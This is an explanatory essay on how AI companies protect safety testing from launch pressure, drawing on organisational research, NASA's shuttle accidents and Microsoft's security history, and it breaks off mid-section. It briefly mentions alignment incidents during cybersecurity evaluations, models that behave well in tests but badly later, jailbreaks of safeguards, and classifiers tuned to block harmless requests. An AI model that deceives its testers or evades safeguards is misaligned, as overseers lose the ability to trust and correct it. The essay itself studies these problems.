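# How safety work inside AI companies holds up against pressure to ship features

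## The conflict between launching and safety work, and the ways companies try to manage it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete to be the first to release the most capable AI model. They also employ safety staff to test their models, delay or restrict them, and sometimes argue against releasing one. The safety staff and the people building the models ultimately answer to the same chief executive. Whether the safety staff can still do their job when a launch date is at stake depends largely on what the company decided beforehand about who can stop a launch, whom that person answers to, and which resources nobody can take from the safety staff.

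*Safety work* means the testing, review, research and engineering a company does to prevent harm from a product, as opposed to adding features or capability. *Production pressure* is the pressure that deadlines, revenue and rivals put on people who must also keep something safe. People in the industry disagree about how far the two can coexist. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that a leading company can get its rivals to improve by setting an example, since job candidates and sometimes customers reward good practice.

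### What safety work consists of

AI companies publish a *system card* with a new model, which reports on its tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives a fair picture of what safety work includes. It covers several kinds of dangerous capability. On chemical and biological weapons, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Other tests measured the model's skill at attacking software and its ability to speed up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, ran its own tests on AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

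Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. They look for deception and other unwanted behaviour, and try to train it away.

Safeguards limit what users can get out of a finished model. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen requests and block the ones that look dangerous, and testers look for ways around them, called "jailbreaks". Safeguards also let a company sell one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everybody and has strong protections in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer protections. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the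 safeguards.

Then somebody has to decide whether all this is good enough to launch.

### One model, from the end of training to release

Imagine a company that finishes training a model on 1 March and has told its largest customers to expect it on 12 April.

AI companies face a conflict between speed and safety before any launch, when they decide whether their own staff can use a new model. Suppose the new model writes better code than the old one. The company's engineers want it immediately, but the safety staff want to test it for a week first. If the head of research refuses the delay, every engineer gains a week of faster work, including those already preparing the next model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for contained research, internal deployment and external deployment. But *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026)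 reports a warning from two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, that in many cases companies had not put internal safeguards in place.

In the third week, the biology testers get a score just below the level at which company policy requires stronger safeguards. A low score can mean a weak model or a weak test, because a model with poor instructions or missing tools performs below its real ability. The testers ask for a week to repeat the work with outside biologists. The product lead may refuse. Refusing saves the week and avoids the risk of finding a score above the threshold, which would require the company to build the stronger safeguards and might add a month.

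A company can sometimes keep a launch date by making its safeguards stricter than necessary. Suppose an outside tester finds a jailbreak before launch, and the engineers want seven days to retrain the classifier and test it again. The product lead could keep the date by having the classifier block far more than it needs to. Anthropic made a similar choice in June 2026. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company explained that it had tuned its safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and an older model then answered instead. This approach reduces delay for the company but inconveniences some users, and it works only for dangers that filtering requests can address.

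In our imaginary company, the executives meet on 9 April. The safety group recommends waiting one more week, the chief executive says no, and the model ships. OpenAI divides authority in a similar way. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

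### Why the conflict is lopsided

An executive can quickly estimate the cost of delaying a launch by a week. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. A late launch puts growth at risk rather than that whole sum, because the older models keep selling. Revenue rose 45% over the previous quarter, or roughly $400 million more in an average week, and some unknown part of such growth depends on having the new model out.

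Delay also reduces a company's lead over its competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead loses about a thirteenth of its lead with each extra week of tests.

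The benefit of delaying a launch for another week of testing is hard to see because it consists of accidents that do not happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that one launch in 200 would cause $100 billion of harm that the extra week would prevent, and that the week would cost at most $400 million. The week is then worth $500 million on average, more than its cost, but in 199 cases out of 200 the person who insisted on it has only a missed date to show for it. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes this problem. Better accounting would not solve a second problem, which is that much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. If four-fifths of it did, the week would be worth only $100 million to the company, and a perfectly informed chief executive who considered only the company's money would refuse to spend $400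 million on it.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study of AI ethics teams, describes similar conflicts. One participant mentioned product teams that did not give ethics staff access to the version of the system that customers would use. Several participants who worked on generative AI said that problems that dominated the news after a release had been known earlier, but fixing them had not been a priority. Participants mostly worked on fairness and responsible use rather than catastrophic risk, and they saw the dispute from one side.

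Safety work takes computing power as well as time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing power, which the company could otherwise have used for research or customers. There is also thin evidence against the assumption that a listed company can never afford to announce a pause. When Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, its shares opened roughly 7% higher, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But this was one morning's trading, and rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend.

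### Seven arrangements

Companies have tried to correct the imbalance in seven main ways, often several at once.

A *release gate* is a required review that can stop or delay a launch. Most gates allow a *waiver*, a recorded permission to launch without meeting a requirement, and a gate's strength depends on who can sign the waiver. OpenAI's framework sets a gate by committing the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Much depends on what counts as "sufficiently", and the leadership, which also wants the launch, can reject its advisers' view of what the safeguards should be.

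An *independent reporting line* means that safety staff report to someone who is not responsible for the launch date. This is partly meant to protect staff who deliver bad news. One participant in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of ethics workers in technology companies, said that the people who had to deliver bad news to product teams were often not senior enough to be making such decisions. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously. The safety and product reporting lines still meet somewhere in the company, usually at the chief executive, so independence depends on how high up they meet and whether the board hears from both sides.

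A *reserved budget* is staff, money or computing power that the company has promised to safety work and closed to other uses. Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, as Nolan reported. These staff count as a reserved budget only if the company cannot quietly move them back when a rival pulls ahead.

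With a *pre-agreed trigger*, a company sets a measurable condition in advance and commits to acting when it is met, for example by halting releases. Software firms use an *error budget*, the amount of failure a service may have in a given period, and stop feature releases when the service has used it up. AI companies write their triggers into a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Capabilities are much harder to measure than downtime, which is one reason to use a date as the trigger instead. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a fingerprint of each saved version of a powerful new model with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using that version internally for anything but safety tests. The wait would be ten days at first and perhaps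 90 later. It is easy to check that the wait is over, but people can still dispute whether a model is powerful enough for the rule to apply. The rule also doesn't require anyone to act on what the tests find.

Companies can change the triggers they set for themselves. After Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company will not follow in practice. It also raised the concern that competitors would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

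*Staff embedded in product teams* try to catch problems before they cause a dispute at a launch meeting. In software, this role usually goes to a *security champion*, a developer on a product team who also represents security there. Champions know the code and have their colleagues' trust. This matters because participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* described turf wars and product staff who resented outsiders "[telling] us what's right on our platform". The drawback is that a champion's own manager is normally responsible for the launch date. This arrangement is nearly the opposite of an independent reporting line, and a company may sensibly want both.

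Companies can reward safety work directly through pay and promotion, for example by tying part of an executive's bonus to it. But *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* found that in the companies it covered, the metrics used to judge staff discouraged attention to ethics. It is also hard to choose what to reward, because nobody can count the accidents that did not happen. Bonus schemes therefore tend to reward completed reviews or closed tickets, and staff will then focus on producing those.

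*Duties imposed from outside* come from laws, regulators, contracts or agreements between companies. Unlike the other six, they can bind competitors too, so a careful company need not fall behind. They also shape companies' internal documents. OpenAI bases the scope of its *Frontier Governance Framework* on California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. The framework applies to models the company has released and, for some risks, to models it uses only internally. Companies' voluntary policies now address competitors too. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

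### Four tests of whether an arrangement held

It is hard to know whether a gate or a reporting line made a difference. The most direct evidence is that it stopped or changed a valuable launch. If a gate has never blocked anything, the products may all have been harmless, or the reviewers may have learned not to object. Even an announced delay may not show that safety work had an effect, because the company might have waited anyway. A reader of StanislavKrym's post raised this possibility about Anthropic's six-week pause, asking whether the company had just finished a round of training and would have spent that time refining the result.

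A safety arrangement should also keep its staff, computing power, access to the real product and enough time to test it. It should outlast the executive who backed it, since an arrangement that depends on one person may end when that person leaves. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* described constant reorganisations as one of the things that disrupted ethics work, and found that companies left the work to individuals who took it up at some risk to their careers.

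The last test is whether harm or defects fell. It matters most, because a well-funded, long-lived review board can pass the other three tests and still do no good if it blocks the wrong things. It also has the weakest evidence. Better testing finds more defects, so the count may rise at first in a company that is improving, and harm may fall for unrelated reasons. Much of the information also comes from the companies themselves. GovAI noted that even Anthropic's newer risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

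### The limits of the comparison with software security

AI companies have only a few years of history to test in this way, while software security has several decades. That history includes Microsoft's *Security Development Lifecycle* (SDL), a mandatory set of security steps from design to release, and *DevSecOps*, the practice of building security checks into the automated process a firm uses to continuously build and release software. People working on software security had much the same disputes over release dates, but the dangers they dealt with differ from those of AI, which affects how much their experience can prove about AI companies.

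Researchers publish security flaws one by one, so a company can count the serious flaws in two versions of a product and compare them. Assessing alignment depends more on judgement. By the time of its system card of 1 September 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company had discussed the change in a risk report in August and attributed it to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The change may well have been right, but it was not based on a count of defects.

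Companies can also patch flaws in ordinary software after release. A company that runs its model on its own computers has some of the same ability, since it can tighten a classifier overnight or withdraw the model. It loses that ability once someone steals the weights or the company publishes them, and an update can't undo a biological attack.

Finally, attackers constantly test software companies' defences, so a firm learns within months whether they work. The comparison with AI is fairly close for safeguards against misuse, which jailbreakers test in the same way, and for protecting model weights from theft. It is weakest for a model that behaves well in every test but badly in some rare situation later, because outsiders don't reliably produce that situation. Even industries with a stronger tradition of proving safety in advance are imperfect guides. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for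 frontier AI training* treats safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe, as a goal. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

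## What research on organisations has measured about safety under deadlines

Researchers studied the conflict between deadlines and safety in factories, drug regulation and spaceflight long before AI companies faced it. Economists modelled how pay divides a worker's attention, and engineers and sociologists reconstructed how accidents build up over years. A smaller group counted the harm that occurs near a deadline.

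### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when it can measure only some of them. Their main example was a teacher whose pupils' test scores reflect basic skills but not curiosity. An engineer who has to ship a feature and make it safe is in a similar position, since only the shipping is easy to measure.

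In the model, the worker receives

pay = β + αx

where β is a fixed wage, x is measured output and α is the bonus for each unit of output. Measured output is effort on shipping plus random noise. Effort on safety does not enter x, so it earns nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom do not conclude that a worker on a fixed wage would neglect it. They assume that people like working up to a point, and will divide that amount of effort however the employer asks.

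A bonus for shipping can draw hours away from safety work. Take an engineer with a 40-hour week who prefers to split it evenly between the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving *h* hours away from the even split bothers the engineer as much as losing *h*² dollars. If the company pays a bonus of *b* dollars for each hour of shipping, the engineer will move *b*/2 hours from safety to shipping. Suppose also that the week's work is worth $10 times the shipping hours times the safety hours, so that a feature with no safety work behind it is worth nothing.

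| Bonus per shipping hour | Shipping hours | Safety hours | Value to the company, before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $4,000 |
| $20 | 30 | 10 | $3,000 |
| $40 | 40 | 0 | $0 |

A manager who looks only at shipping sees output double. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's stricter version, the worker has no preference between the tasks, so they shift all their effort to the measured one for even a tiny bonus.

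When the worker still does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²m)

B₁ is the value to the company of a little more shipping effort, B₂ is the value of a little more safety effort, and k is how much safety effort each extra unit of shipping effort displaces. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and m is how steeply the worker's cost of effort rises. At the even split in the example, another hour of shipping is worth $200 but displaces an hour of safety work also worth $200, so the numerator and the best bonus are both zero.

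The formula leads to two remedies. The company can weaken the shipping bonus, which is the only way to make safety effort relatively more attractive when it cannot measure that effort. Or it can separate the jobs, giving the safety work to a colleague on a fixed salary. An engineer with no safety duties has no safety effort to displace, so k is zero and a strong shipping bonus does not reduce safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two otherwise identical workers should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest. They also find that two workers should never share responsibility for a task, which counts against the idea that safety is everybody's job. A company can reward safety directly, as Microsoft later did by linking pay to security, but only to the extent that it can measure safety.

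The model leaves out the conflict that separate jobs can create between testers and engineers. A tester's findings can cost an engineer a bonus, which gives the engineer a reason to dispute them or to keep the tester away from the product. Some tasks also can't be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that a worker paid for speed may always be able to take less care over details, and much of safe programming depends on that care.

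Holmstrom and Milgrom's partial answer is that an employer who cannot reward a task can forbid the activities that compete with it. They interpret bureaucracy's rigid limits as a sensible response to poor measurement. A release gate works this way. Engineers cannot collect the reward for shipping until somebody has done the safety work, although the safety work itself is no better rewarded.

### Harm near deadlines, earnings targets and races

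The model predicts that quality falls when people chase a measurable target. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested something close to this. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for deciding on new drugs, and its decisions began to cluster just before them. The paper compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high in the deadline group, and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the agency's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

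These figures are imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be modest or very large. FDA staff also disputed the data in letters to the journal. Reviewers may also take longer over doubtful drugs, which would put more of those drugs near the deadline even if nobody rushed.

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied another kind of target, stock analysts' profit forecasts, by matching them with the same companies' workplace injury records. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at firms that met or narrowly beat the forecast than at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. The firms that only just made it had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending, which may explain the extra injuries. The companies weren't randomly assigned to these groups,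 so firms that barely reach their forecasts may differ in other ways. Under-reporting is also a problem, but if managers under pressure hide more injuries, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

The closest comparison with AI companies comes from *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein's (2025) study of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and often race rival laboratories to publish first. The field's shared database contains objective measures of how well each published structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein estimated in advance how important each protein was likely to be. The more promising proteins attracted more competitors, and scientists worked out their structures faster but less well.

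Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins had lower-quality structures just because they were harder to work on. The relationship between importance and poor quality was much weaker among research groups whose funding and careers depended less on publishing first, which makes racing a more convincing explanation. A rushed protein structure is easier to put right than a dangerous model whose weights are public, because a rival can later publish a better structure.

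I would not apply any of these percentages to an AI launch. The effect was in the same direction in all three settings, though the kinds of pressure differed, and the protein study best addresses the objection that hard cases explain the whole effect.

Evidence from inside technology companies comes mainly from interviews. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on the responsible use of AI. Many described companies that acted only after bad publicity or complaints, and performance measures that gave them little credit for preventing problems. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) found the same problem with performance measures. Both studies fit the two-task model well, but they are now mostly of historical interest because they describe fairness and ethics teams, largely before the present race between frontier companies.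 Interviews also cannot show how many products were released in a worse state because of these problems.

### The capability trap

The two-task model covers a single choice about how to spend a working week. Repenning and Sterman explain how a temporary rush can become permanent, drawing on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked.

Their argument starts with a team that is behind target. The team can work longer hours, or it can improve its tools and methods so that every later hour produces more. The gains from improvement last longer but take months or years to appear, so managers press for more work now. Once people have no spare hours left, they make time by skipping maintenance, training and documentation.

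When a team under pressure cuts back on maintenance and improvement, output rises at first because its machines and methods do not deteriorate immediately. When they do deteriorate, the team falls behind again and managers respond with more pressure, which leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*. *The Capability Trap*, a 2017 conference abstract, applies the idea to cases as different as American health care and the fatal collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis.

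Managers find the trap hard to recognise because the early results mislead them. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs six more hours of productive work per person each week and pressures the staff to provide them. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six extra hours and concludes that the staff had been slacking for all six. This conclusion overestimates the effect of pressure on effort by a factor of three and makes the manager more likely to apply pressure next time.

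Staff make this worse by hiding what they have skipped. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because each concealed known defects and hoped somebody else's would be found first. An executive in that position does not have to decide whether to overrule a safety warning, because nobody raises it at the meeting.

A safety team at an AI company could fall into the same trap. Suppose testing a model by hand takes three weeks, and two engineers could cut that to one by spending a quarter building automated tests. With a launch every month, the team can never spare them for that long. It keeps testing by hand, falls further behind as models become more complicated, and starts to drop tests. A reserved budget would help only if it pays for building better tests as well as running the next round.

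### Drift towards the edge of safe operation

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, studied the same pressure across whole industries. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) starts from the idea that written rules never settle every detail of a job, so people keep trying small variations. These variations have three limits. Past one, the organisation goes bankrupt; past another, the staff have more work than they can bear; and past the third, the work is no longer safe.

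Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the work closer to the limit of what is safe. People notice cost and effort every day, but usually nothing reminds them daily of where the safety limit is.

Extra layers of protection can hide a gradual loss of safety. An AI company might test a model for dangerous knowledge and also run a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. The testers might then shorten their work because they expect the classifier to catch whatever they miss, and the classifier team might relax its settings because the model passed its tests. Each decision looks harmless while the other layer holds, and neither team can see how much the other has cut back. Rasmussen concluded that such defences tend to degenerate when the pressure to save money dominates.

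Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, after its crew sailed with the bow doors open. He traced the accident back through ship design, cargo handling, passenger numbers, harbour design and timetable pressure. People in separate departments had each made local savings, and none of them could see the combined result. Rasmussen thought that removing the final mistake would probably only have postponed the accident.

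If a company widens its safety margin, people may use it up by working faster. A safety campaign counters the pressure to work faster, but only for as long as somebody keeps it going. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the limit of safe work is and let them practise working near it. Software firms do something similar with error budgets, which let a team see how much more failure is allowed.

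The theory's main weakness is its heavy reliance on evidence from accidents. An investigator who starts from a shipwreck will always find savings and shortcuts in the years before it, but most companies do the same, and most do not have a disaster. Rasmussen explains convincingly how drift can happen, but accident reports don't show how often it ends in harm, or how often an organisation notices and corrects it.

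### Normalisation of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how a group of competent people can lose sight of the limit altogether. NASA's space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had been finding damage to such rings since the second shuttle flight, although the design allowed for none.

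Vaughan found that the shuttle engineers repeatedly went through the same steps. When somebody noticed damage, the engineers formally recorded it as a risk, tested and analysed it, concluded that enough margin remained, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew and came back safely. The next time they saw damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of the original design. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

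The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers withdrew the recommendation. Vaughan argued that the managers had largely followed the rules, and that years of production pressure had shaped what they regarded as normal engineering. She rejected the more obvious interpretation that they knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. The difference matters when designing safeguards, because punishment might deter a manager who knowingly breaks a rule but does little about a group that sincerely believes the risk is acceptable.

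Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way. A piece of insulating foam fell from *Columbia*'s fuel tank at launch in January 2003 and damaged its wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven more astronauts. Foam had hit shuttles many times before. A couple of flights earlier, a piece had left a four-inch dent in a metal ring on one of the boosters. Ralph Roe, a NASA engineer who was involved, told Federal News Network that strike should have been the perfect close call. At the next flight readiness review, NASA decided the foam was no threat to safety and kept flying.

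The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the causes of the accident. An AI company could make the same error with a test score. If a model slightly exceeds a limit, ships with a waiver and causes no visible harm, the next team may treat its score as the new limit. A release limit can weaken this way without anyone abolishing it, and a record of waivers helps only if someone compares them with the original requirement.

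### NASA's independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board paid particular attention to money, because NASA had already tried to make its safety staff independent. After the *Challenger* accident, a presidential commission recommended a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency and was independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created the office within months. But in 1990 Congress's auditors pointed out that safety staff elsewhere in the agency still got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. According to the board, NASA had not changed this when *Columbia* was lost.

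Warwick reported that the shuttle programme lost 40% of its budget and workforce in the 1990s. In 2002 an outside task force found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving such a body one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight. NASA's managers told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the board found that this was not true in practice.

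The board recommended an independent technical authority. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would own the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, explained the reason to Warwick, saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Part of the idea came from the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarines, in which people outside the project have to approve any waiver, according to a transcript published by the Department of Energy.

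The board's recommendation combined several arrangements that AI companies use: a release gate, control over waivers, an independent reporting line and a reserved budget. Rasmussen had argued that a shift in regulation from detailed rules to general objectives would make the separate safety organisation obsolete and merge it with ordinary management. But the board had just examined an agency whose safety staff depended on ordinary management, and it wanted the two further apart.

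NASA at first followed the recommendation fairly closely. It gave the authority to named experts, called warrant holders, who were funded from a central pool and did not report to programme managers. Soon afterwards, in 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA began moving the authority into its existing engineering departments. The engineers would still have a separate chain of command from the programme managers, and the two would meet only at the top of the agency.

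Griffin (2013), in *The Role of Governance*, defended this design. Programme managers want to finish on time and within budget, while engineers want to do the work perfectly, and Griffin thought that one side would always dominate if both reported to the same person. Shuttle flight STS-121 tested the design in 2006. The programme side decided to launch, but the engineering and safety side appealed because it feared that more foam would come off the tank. The dispute went up to Griffin.

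Griffin thought the process had worked well, since a decision of that size deserved top management's attention. The separate chain of command ensured that the objection reached the person in charge, but he still chose to launch. The crew came home safely, which does not prove that Griffin was right, since the shuttle had also returned safely after nearly every earlier foam strike. OpenAI's leadership can also overrule its safety advisers, so the outcome there likewise depends on who hears the appeal.

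NASA's technical authority has outlasted several administrators in one form or another. By 2025 it let employees take safety concerns to leaders outside their direct chain of command, according to a CNN story carried by KVIA. That year NASA staff signed Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*, a formal dissent from planned cuts that also objected to changes to the technical authority. They wanted any changes to be made for the sake of safety, not to prepare for smaller budgets. One employee would speak to CNN about the plans only anonymously, for fear of retribution, which is a bad sign in an agency with a formal channel for disagreement.

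Schedule pressure later returned at NASA. In 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule, whose thrusters malfunctioned on the way. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned in another spacecraft in March 2025. After an investigation, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership rather than hardware, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The investigators described leaders as "overly risk-tolerant". Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had built up schedule pressure and left decision-makers tired.

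NASA was also slow to admit how serious the flight had been. In ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026), Isaacman says it should have been classed as a serious mishap from the start, and blames internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule. Deciding what counts as an anomaly was one of the powers the Columbia board had wanted to take away from people with a schedule to keep. Still, NASA refused to put the astronauts back in the capsule, even though this considerably embarrassed both the agency and Boeing. I think NASA's arrangements handled one dramatic decision better than months of small ones.

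### When safety and output rise together

Safety work does not always reduce output. Repenning and Sterman describe plants that escaped the capability trap and became both safer and more productive. In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, while its machines were available 10% to 15% less of the time. Its mechanics were so busy with repairs that they neglected the maintenance that would have prevented the breakdowns.

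A team led by a manager, Winston Ledet, turned the problem into a game in which employees ran a simulated plant and saw the results of their decisions within hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% in plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% in 23 comparable plants that had not.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the same programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. The managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. Safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level, and the refinery earned 77 cents more on each barrel of oil. BP had announced in 1996 that it would close the plant, but found a buyer two years later.

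These are success stories that the people involved helped to document, and the plants were not chosen at random. The employees who stayed at Lima also had an unusually strong motive, since they were trying to save their jobs. Despite the gains at Du Pont, company-wide cuts took people away from the programme and limited its spread, and Ledet took early retirement.

There is better evidence that managers can change priorities without new organisational structures. The psychologist Dov Zohar studied *safety climate*, the staff's shared sense of how much safety really matters when it conflicts with speed. *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) describes a field experiment in which supervisors and their managers received weekly figures on how often the supervisors talked to their workers about safety. Supervisors in the experimental groups began to raise safety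 more often, and minor injuries fell, while supervisors in the control groups did not change.

Most research on safety climate relies on questionnaires, whose results can be hard to interpret. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) combined many such studies in *Safety climate and injuries* and found that past injuries predicted a company's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. A poor score may partly result from past accidents, so an AI company that surveys its staff about safety culture should not treat the answers as a forecast of accidents.

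*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) had a stronger design. California's workplace safety agency had chosen some of its inspections at random, so the researchers could compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that the agency could just as easily have picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% after an inspection, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no measurable loss of jobs or sales, though they could have missed small losses. Finding unguarded machines is also much easier than finding deception in an AI model.

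Safety and output seem most likely to rise together when the same fault causes both accidents and lost production. A leaking pump endangers people and stops the plant, so fixing it improves both safety and output, provided that managers can accept several months of higher costs. Some AI safety work is like this. A model that deletes a customer's files is both dangerous and hard to sell, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may work perfectly for every paying customer, and then the company gets almost no commercial return from weeks of testing.

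## Microsoft, 2002 to 2014: the Trustworthy Computing memo and the Security Development Lifecycle

For years Microsoft, too, saw little commercial return from making its software harder to attack. That began to change in July 2001, when a worm called Code Red spread through the company's web server software, Internet Information Services (IIS). A worm copies itself between computers without anybody opening a file. Code Red infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to a news report cited in Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. A second worm, Nimda, followed in September, and some customers began to reconsider using IIS.

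Security staff had little power at Microsoft. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handled reports of flaws, belonged to the marketing organisation for Windows Server. Christopher Budd, who joined the center in April 2001, wrote in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that product groups often resisted fixing flaws. His team kept a list of the groups' usual excuses, including that nobody had found the flaw yet and nobody would. Hurried fixes also caused problems. In June 2001 Microsoft needed three patches in eight days for one flaw in its Exchange email server because the first two could crash the server, according to Redmond Magazine's *Users Report Frustration with Redmonds Recent Security Record* (2001).

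Microsoft had already tried to improve its security. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) describes a central team that advised product groups on security. Michael Howard, a security engineer on the team, later said in a collection of memoirs from Microsoft that the work went well with individual groups but "simply wasn't scalable". The advisers kept answering the same basic questions. In autumn 2001 the company added the Strategic Technology Protection Program, which gave customers tools to lock down and patch their systems. The tools helped protect software customers had already bought, but they didn't change how Microsoft wrote the next version. According to *Gates* (Fisher, 2002), the company had always gone back to putting usability first after promising better security.

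### The memo of 15 January 2002

Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, announced an initiative called Trustworthy Computing in an email to all employees. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the full text. Gates wrote that "we need to choose security" when the choice was between adding features and fixing security problems. He also made a commercial case for this, arguing that people would not use .NET, Microsoft's upcoming platform for building software and online services, unless they trusted it.

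Trustworthy Computing was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) gave it a better chance than the others because it came from the top of the company and covered every product group. But the rule in the memo can settle a dispute only after someone has found and raised a security problem. Gates did not create a review that could stop a release, or name anyone with the power to refuse one.

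### Two months without new features

Microsoft had recently tested a way of acting on the memo. In late 2001, the team finishing part of .NET stopped all other work to look for security flaws until it thought the product was safe enough to ship. Between one and two thousand people took part. Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported that the managers of Windows, a much larger project, planned to suspend new development for all of February 2002.

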